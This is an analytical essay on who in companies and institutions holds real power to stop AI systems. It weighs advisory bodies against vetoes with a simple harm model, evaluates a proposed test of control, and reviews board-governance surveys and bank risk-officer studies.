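The weakness of the advisory role became clear in January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations. The Oversight Board could still rule on individual posts but could not suspend the new policy. It criticised the overhaul that April and made 17 related recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

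The Oversight Board also depends on Meta for information. A whistleblower, not the board, told the public about cross-check, Meta's system for giving posts by prominent users extra reviews before removing them. In its five-year report, the board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Its funding is more secure, because Meta pays into a trust and cannot take back money it has committed. Meta still chooses whether to add more, and in May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

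### When advice is enough

Advice works well when the decider already wants to avoid the harm. An executive who bore the full loss of 200 would stop if the chance of harm exceeded 5 per cent, so learning that the chance was 20 per cent, not 2, would change the decision. The same is true of many everyday questions. A company that would itself lose money from a faulty AI system has good reason to listen to its engineers, and a veto would only slow it down.

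Publicity can also make advice effective, because an executive who defies published advice may lose customers, staff and reputation. In the model, the executive who launches at a 20 per cent chance of harm expects to come out 6 ahead, and would stop if these losses exceeded 6. Publicity seems to have had this effect in the cross-check affair. After the system became public, the Oversight Board investigated it and made 32 recommendations. Meta later reported a 96 per cent fall in resolution time for 90 per cent of the tasks in its review queues.

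Older institutions have relied on the same effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe Sweden's Council on Legislation, in which senior judges say publicly whether a bill is legally sound. They cannot stop the bill, but the public can see when a government goes ahead despite their objections. The Catholic Church's devil's advocate argued against every candidate for sainthood but could not refuse one. After the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, Pope John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined. Other parts of the procedure changed at the same time, so the loss of the advocate cannot explain the whole increase, but someone who can only argue may still slow decisions down.

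But publicity has to reach people who care, and its penalty has to last. The former members of Axon's ethics board published their full reasons for the 8–4 vote only after they had resigned. A frontier developer's advisers may be unable to reveal a dangerous capability without helping attackers. The penalty would also have to grow with the value of the launch. If the launch were worth 100 to the executive instead of 10, a penalty of 6 would make no difference. Advisers can use their strongest protest, resignation, only once, and the company can then appoint more agreeable people.

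### Vetoes that fail

A binding right is no better than advice if its holder has the same incentives as the person it is meant to check. Suppose a safety officer earns a bonus of 1 when a system launches and would bear a hundredth of any harm, a loss of 2. The officer would then stop a launch only if the chance of harm were above 50 per cent, as the executive would. A developer can create this problem just by linking the officer's pay to the company's share price.

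Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor with the power to stop a developer should have fixed terms, declared financial interests and a waiting period before staff move between it and the developer. They admit that these rules reduce dependence but do not end it.

Other people with the power to order a pause have the right incentives but never use that power. NASA's managers could have grounded the space shuttle before the Columbia accident, but by then they had come to see foam strikes as routine. One remedy is to record and review each decision not to order a pause, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend.

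A veto may influence decisions even if it is never used. Regulators often begin with a warning, and a company has more reason to take it seriously if it believes an order could follow. From outside, a veto that works through this threat looks the same as one whose holder is afraid to use it. To tell them apart, someone can check whether warnings changed any decisions, or order a stop as a test.

### If a rival launches anyway

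Pausing one system may do little good if a competitor releases a similar one. In the model, a launch with a 20 per cent chance of harm has an expected harm of 40 and a benefit of 10. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, pausing reduces expected harm by only 4 and gives up the benefit of 10. A pause is worth ordering only if the chance of a rival causing the same harm is below 75 per cent.

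This objection justifies stopping less often, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision with the executive. A veto holder who weighed all the consequences could account for the rival and allow the launch. The executive gains from believing that the rival will launch, and so may believe it too readily. The objection is also weaker for accidents inside a company, where each developer's risk adds to the total.

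Where the objection does hold, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that outside powers to stop training and releases take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up, much as some treaties bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them. They also say rivals would need to check one another, and point to a 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. They think a law must eventually follow, because a developer that refused to sign could still carry on.

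### A test of who can say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should. Warning, auditing and recommending do not count as control on their own.

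The definition is better for requiring more than a right of veto. By this standard, someone who cannot detect a problem has no control over it, whatever authority the bylaws give them. The definition also accounts for timing, since a committee that can halt a release has no control over an accident in testing two months earlier.

The definition's main flaw is that it holds people accountable for failing to stop a dangerous system but not for stopping a useful one. That same incentive produced the overcautious veto holder in the model. The paper later adds a fast right of appeal against a stop and acknowledges that a low threshold would disrupt safe work. The definition itself should include these protections.

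The paper also sets a test for any organisation that says it has control over its AI. The answer must include four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement came into force, or will
- a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened

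The test helps expose vague promises. Axon could have named Smith as the person who decided on the drones, but its advisers had no power to stop them. Anthropic could name the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust chooses directors and cannot itself halt a model.

Meta's Oversight Board does well on three of the four points when it rules on individual posts. It has a starting date, it publishes the number of its decisions, and it has repeatedly overturned Meta's decisions. But it would fail the fourth, a single named owner, because it decides as a group. A court with several judges would fail for the same reason. Publishing how each member voted would serve the same purpose for bodies that vote.

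The third requirement leaves the organisation too much choice about what to report. A company could report how many decisions it had recorded and leave out how many had changed. In Meta's figures, the same set of recommendations can produce a success rate of 19 per cent or 74 per cent, depending on the measure used.

An organisation can also pass the test without having any control. Suppose an insurer names its chief risk officer, gives a date, reports that six decisions changed after a challenge, and admits that nobody has ever used or tested the switch for its claims agent. That answer is acceptable under the paper's rules, even though the switch might not work. It is still useful, because customers and regulators would know what to ask next.

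The paper also does not show that organisations which pass the test cause less harm. It lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, but describes them as illustrations rather than evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

The proposal's first practical step is for a developer to publish who holds each power, which does not count as control under the proposal's own definition. The proposal defends this as a start that one company can make next week without waiting for a contract or a law. An independent body would judge the answers in public only in the second step, and it could not stop anything either. According to the proposal, most developers would probably publish something, but much of it would be fluent and impossible to check. Until the contract or law arrives, the proposal therefore depends on customers, investors and journalists to penalize developers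 for poor answers.

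## How common are these powers, and do they reduce harm?

There is no reliable count of the companies that have given a named person the power to stop an AI system, and no good evidence yet on whether those companies do less harm. There are many surveys of boards and AI, but most cover how often directors discuss AI, how well they understand it, or what their company tells investors about it. The hypothetical insurer could do well on all three without anyone having accepted the 500 wrongful refusals.

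### Attention, knowledge and disclosure

In late 2025 the consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects asked 772 directors and executives worldwide how far their board was integrating AI into its oversight. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) reports that 26 per cent had AI on the agenda at every meeting. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025) found 17 per cent among 695 respondents at the start of 2025. Attention may have grown in between, but the two firms surveyed different people, so the figures don't show by how much.

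NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), from the US National Association of Corporate Directors, covers the AI oversight activities that boards have performed. Of 146 respondents, 62 per cent reported setting aside time for the full board to discuss AI, but only 27 per cent reported writing AI oversight into committee charters. Even if the respondents were typical, the sample is so small that the true charter figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 35 per cent. The figure is also getting old, and the next survey may not update it, because NACD (2026) chose strategy execution, risk and human capital as the topics.

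The charter question is the most relevant to decision rights, because a charter can give a committee the power to decide. But a charter can also just add AI to the list of things the committee monitors, and the survey did not distinguish between the two.

An often-repeated figure is that two-thirds of directors say their boards don't know enough about AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* credits it to the accounting firm EY, but it almost certainly comes from Deloitte's survey, where the figure was 66 per cent according to Marks, Abrash and Probst's *Governance of AI* (2025). The same article says that only 23 per cent of directors call themselves fluent in AI, but that number comes from 130 executives, mostly at US public companies, who were rating their boards, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

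The most recent large survey is PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Asked to pick up to three skills their board needed to strengthen, 71 per cent picked AI. More worryingly, 82 per cent rated the metrics linking AI's results and risks to business performance as fair or poor, or received none, according to OKDIARIO's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*. These boards have the formal right to overrule managers but probably have little real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

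Disclosure has grown fastest. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 12 per cent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a risk in their filings in 2023. Its *AI risks disclosure 2025* (2025) put the share at 72 per cent in filings up to mid-August 2025, and a later count, using data as of December, put it at 83 per cent. Companies have a good legal reason to list a risk, because investors can sue over one they left out. Listing a risk costs almost nothing, and it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a launch.

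EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) also examines what companies publish rather than what directors know. Among 80 of the Fortune 100, the share citing AI risk as part of the board's oversight rose from 16 to 48 per cent in a year, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Board Oversight of AI Triples Since ’24* (2025). EY found that 44 per cent of these companies mentioned AI expertise in director biographies or skills lists, while the Conference Board found it among fewer than 3 per cent of S&P 500 directors. Both figures could be right, because a company counts if just one of its directors has AI expertise. Differences in how the two organisations defined expertise probably also help explain the gap.

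### The few questions about power

Pearl Meyer, a pay and leadership consultancy, asked 108 directors and executives in February and March 2026 who was responsible for AI. Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, reports that 90 per cent of the directors said top executives and the people who report to them were responsible for leading AI. The executives disagreed about who among them was accountable. About a third named the top team as a group, 27 per cent individual business leaders, 22 per cent the level below the top team, and 17 per cent the heads of functions such as finance and legal.

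Directors were also more likely to value clear ownership and decision rights, which 45 per cent of them placed among the three most important factors in AI readiness, compared with 22 per cent of executives. Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey, explains that executives see many people working with AI and so worry less about who owns it. That is a fair description of the work, but one person can still decide whether a system runs when many people use it. The sample is small, so a few different answers could have changed these percentages noticeably.

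Protiviti asked which executives were accountable for the success of AI projects and let respondents choose several. The survey found that 63 per cent of respondents named the chief executive, 41 per cent the technology or information chief, 35 per cent the operations chief and 33 per cent the finance chief. These add up to 172 per cent, so many companies must hold two or more people accountable. Being accountable for a project's success gives an executive a reason to launch it but does not create a duty to stop it.

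ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* reports a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 64 per cent of UK firms placed accountability for AI decisions with top executives or above, against 54 per cent elsewhere. Only 39 per cent of the UK firms had a single named executive. Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026) summarises the Conference Board's finding that 52 per cent of companies have a central AI council or something similar and 12 per cent have no formal coordination. It is unknown whether those councils can reject a system, and the insurer's AI committee, which only "noted" the papers, would have counted as a council.

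The best evidence on stopping AI systems comes from a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. More than 3,400 of them responded. ISACA (2026) reports that 56 per cent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32 per cent thought it could do so within an hour. When asked who would be responsible if AI caused serious harm, 28 per cent said the board or executives, and 20 per cent did not know.

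ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39 per cent of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 per cent said their organisation had one and tested it regularly. These are percentages of people, not of organisations, so a respondent's colleagues may know of a process that the respondent doesn't. But the respondents work in this field, and an organisation whose security staff don't know how to stop a system will probably be slow to stop it. The third of respondents who expect to stop one within an hour may be optimistic, given that even OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026.

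| Power | Closest survey result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | 39% of UK firms make a named executive accountable for AI decisions (KPMG). | Whether that executive may refuse a system |
| Funding | 9% of boards have approved an annual budget for AI projects (NACD). | Whether any of the money is reserved for safeguards |
| Purchasing | None of these surveys reports one. | Who can refuse to sign a contract |
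| Granting exceptions | None of these surveys reports one, though US agencies must publish their waivers. | How often companies depart from their own rules |
| Pausing | 12% of professionals report a documented, regularly tested shutdown process (ISACA). | Who may order the shutdown, and whether anyone has |

The funding figure is easy to misread because boards normally approve the company's whole budget. A board that never voted on AI separately may still have approved the spending as part of that budget.

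### Do companies with attentive boards do better?

Consultancies often report benefits from board oversight of AI. In Protiviti's survey, AI was on the agenda at every board meeting for 63 per cent of organisations with high returns from AI, but only 13 per cent of those with low returns. The survey's other figures imply that more than 40 per cent of the boards that always discuss AI report high returns, against about 9 per cent of the rest. Protiviti's press release *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) describes boards as "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns" if they make AI a standing item.

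The cause could easily run the other way, because a company whose AI projects are making money has more to tell its directors. Technology, media and telecommunications companies may also get more from AI whatever their directors do, and 55 per cent of their boards discuss it at every meeting. The same person rated both the returns and the board's attention, so someone enthusiastic about AI might have rated both too highly.

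Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* has the same weakness. In its survey, 59 per cent of organisations with strong board oversight said AI was speeding up innovation, compared with 31 per cent of all respondents. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) at least uses market data. Between 2022 and 2025, S&P 500 companies that spent more than 0.5 per cent of revenue on AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21 per cent, while those that spent less trailed it by 2 per cent. But this comparison is based on spending rather than oversight, and companies that are already doing well can afford to spend more. All three firms also advise companies on AI, so they stand to gain from the conclusion.

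None of these studies counts incidents. Even one that did could mislead, because careful companies are more likely both to create a pause authority and to avoid accidents for other reasons. Companies with a pause authority could therefore have fewer incidents even if the authority had no effect.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident in a year | 5% | 15% | 10% |
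| Companies with a pause authority | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected incidents among them | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Companies without one | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Expected incidents among them | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Companies with the authority have barely half as many incidents as companies without it, and a researcher who couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones would attribute the whole difference to the authority.

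Differences in detection can hide a real benefit in the same way. Suppose the authority cuts incidents from 20 to 10 per 100 companies, but companies with it also have better monitoring and notice nine in ten of their incidents, while the others notice only three in ten. Companies with the authority will then record 9 incidents per 100 companies and the others 6, so the safer group will look more dangerous.

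### What happened at banks

Banking provides a better test because the 2008 financial crisis hit banks at about the same time, when some had powerful risk officers and others had weak ones or none.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected, among other things, whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Relative pay is a useful indicator of the risk officer's influence because companies publish what their top executives earn but seldom disclose whose views prevail in internal disagreements.

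Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses the next. This held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks can't explain it. A new, more cautious chief executive still could, by both promoting the risk officer and cutting back risky lending.

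*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual marks of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no significant link to performance or a negative one. The AI surveys measure something similar to general board quality, which seems to have helped banks less than having the risk officer report to the board.

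Neither study shows that a veto works. A well-paid officer with access to the directors may still only advise, and reporting to the board may have helped mainly by letting bad news reach it without going through the chief executive. Banks also chose their own arrangements, and Aebi and colleagues examined a single crisis, in which a bank could have done well simply because it had bought few risky mortgages.

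Both studies mainly measure what happened to the banks themselves. A bank that sold its worst loans before the crash would look well managed, even though the losses still hurt people. The results are therefore less useful for AI, where much of the harm falls on outsiders. They apply fairly well to an insurer's losses from wrong payments, less well to the customers it wrongly refuses, and poorly to attacks aided by a frontier developer's model. Bank risk officers could also draw on decades of records about which borrowers default, while nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

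### Records that could settle the question

Better evidence would start with records of decisions. An insurance supervisor could require every firm it regulates to keep the same four records and match them to later incidents.

| Decision | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Who accepted the risk, and the harm they expected | The harm over the following year |
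| Exception | The rule, the dates and the expected extra harm | Incidents while it was in force, and on similar systems without one |
| Challenge | The objection, its date, and whether the decision changed | Whether the predicted problem occurred |
| Pause, or a decision not to pause | The times of the alert, the order and the actual stop, and the estimated chance of a fault | Whether the fault was real, and the harm done by stopping or continuing |

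The firms would also have to report how many systems they run and how heavily they use them, since ten incidents in a million claims is a much lower rate than ten in a thousand. They should count the useful systems they rejected or delayed, because otherwise the risk officer who obstructed the most would appear to be the best. Someone outside the firm would need to define what counts as an incident and look for unreported ones.

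A study of whether the authority to order a pause reduces serious AI incidents would need many companies. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies have such an incident each year and that the authority would halve this. Even if researchers could assign the authority at random, they would need about 430 companies with it and 430 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A study of incidents at individual systems, or of near misses, could use fewer companies because there would be more events to count.

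From December 2027, the EU's duty to suspend unsafe high-risk systems will cover insurers' systems for pricing life insurance but probably not their AI agents for handling claims. If incidents then fell faster among the pricing systems, that would be some evidence that the law helped. Other duties, such as human oversight, start on the same day, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the duty to suspend. Supervisors would also have to start counting incidents in both groups before the law applies.

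There are too few frontier developers to measure the effect of these powers by comparing companies. SaferAI's study of safety frameworks covered only twelve, and comparing six companies that have a given power with six that don't would reveal almost nothing about rare disasters. Researchers would instead have to study individual decisions, checking how long each alert took to lead to a stop and whether anyone had raised the problem earlier. They would need complete records, which companies may not volunteer. California's lawsuit already accuses OpenAI of telling the public about only some of its incidents.
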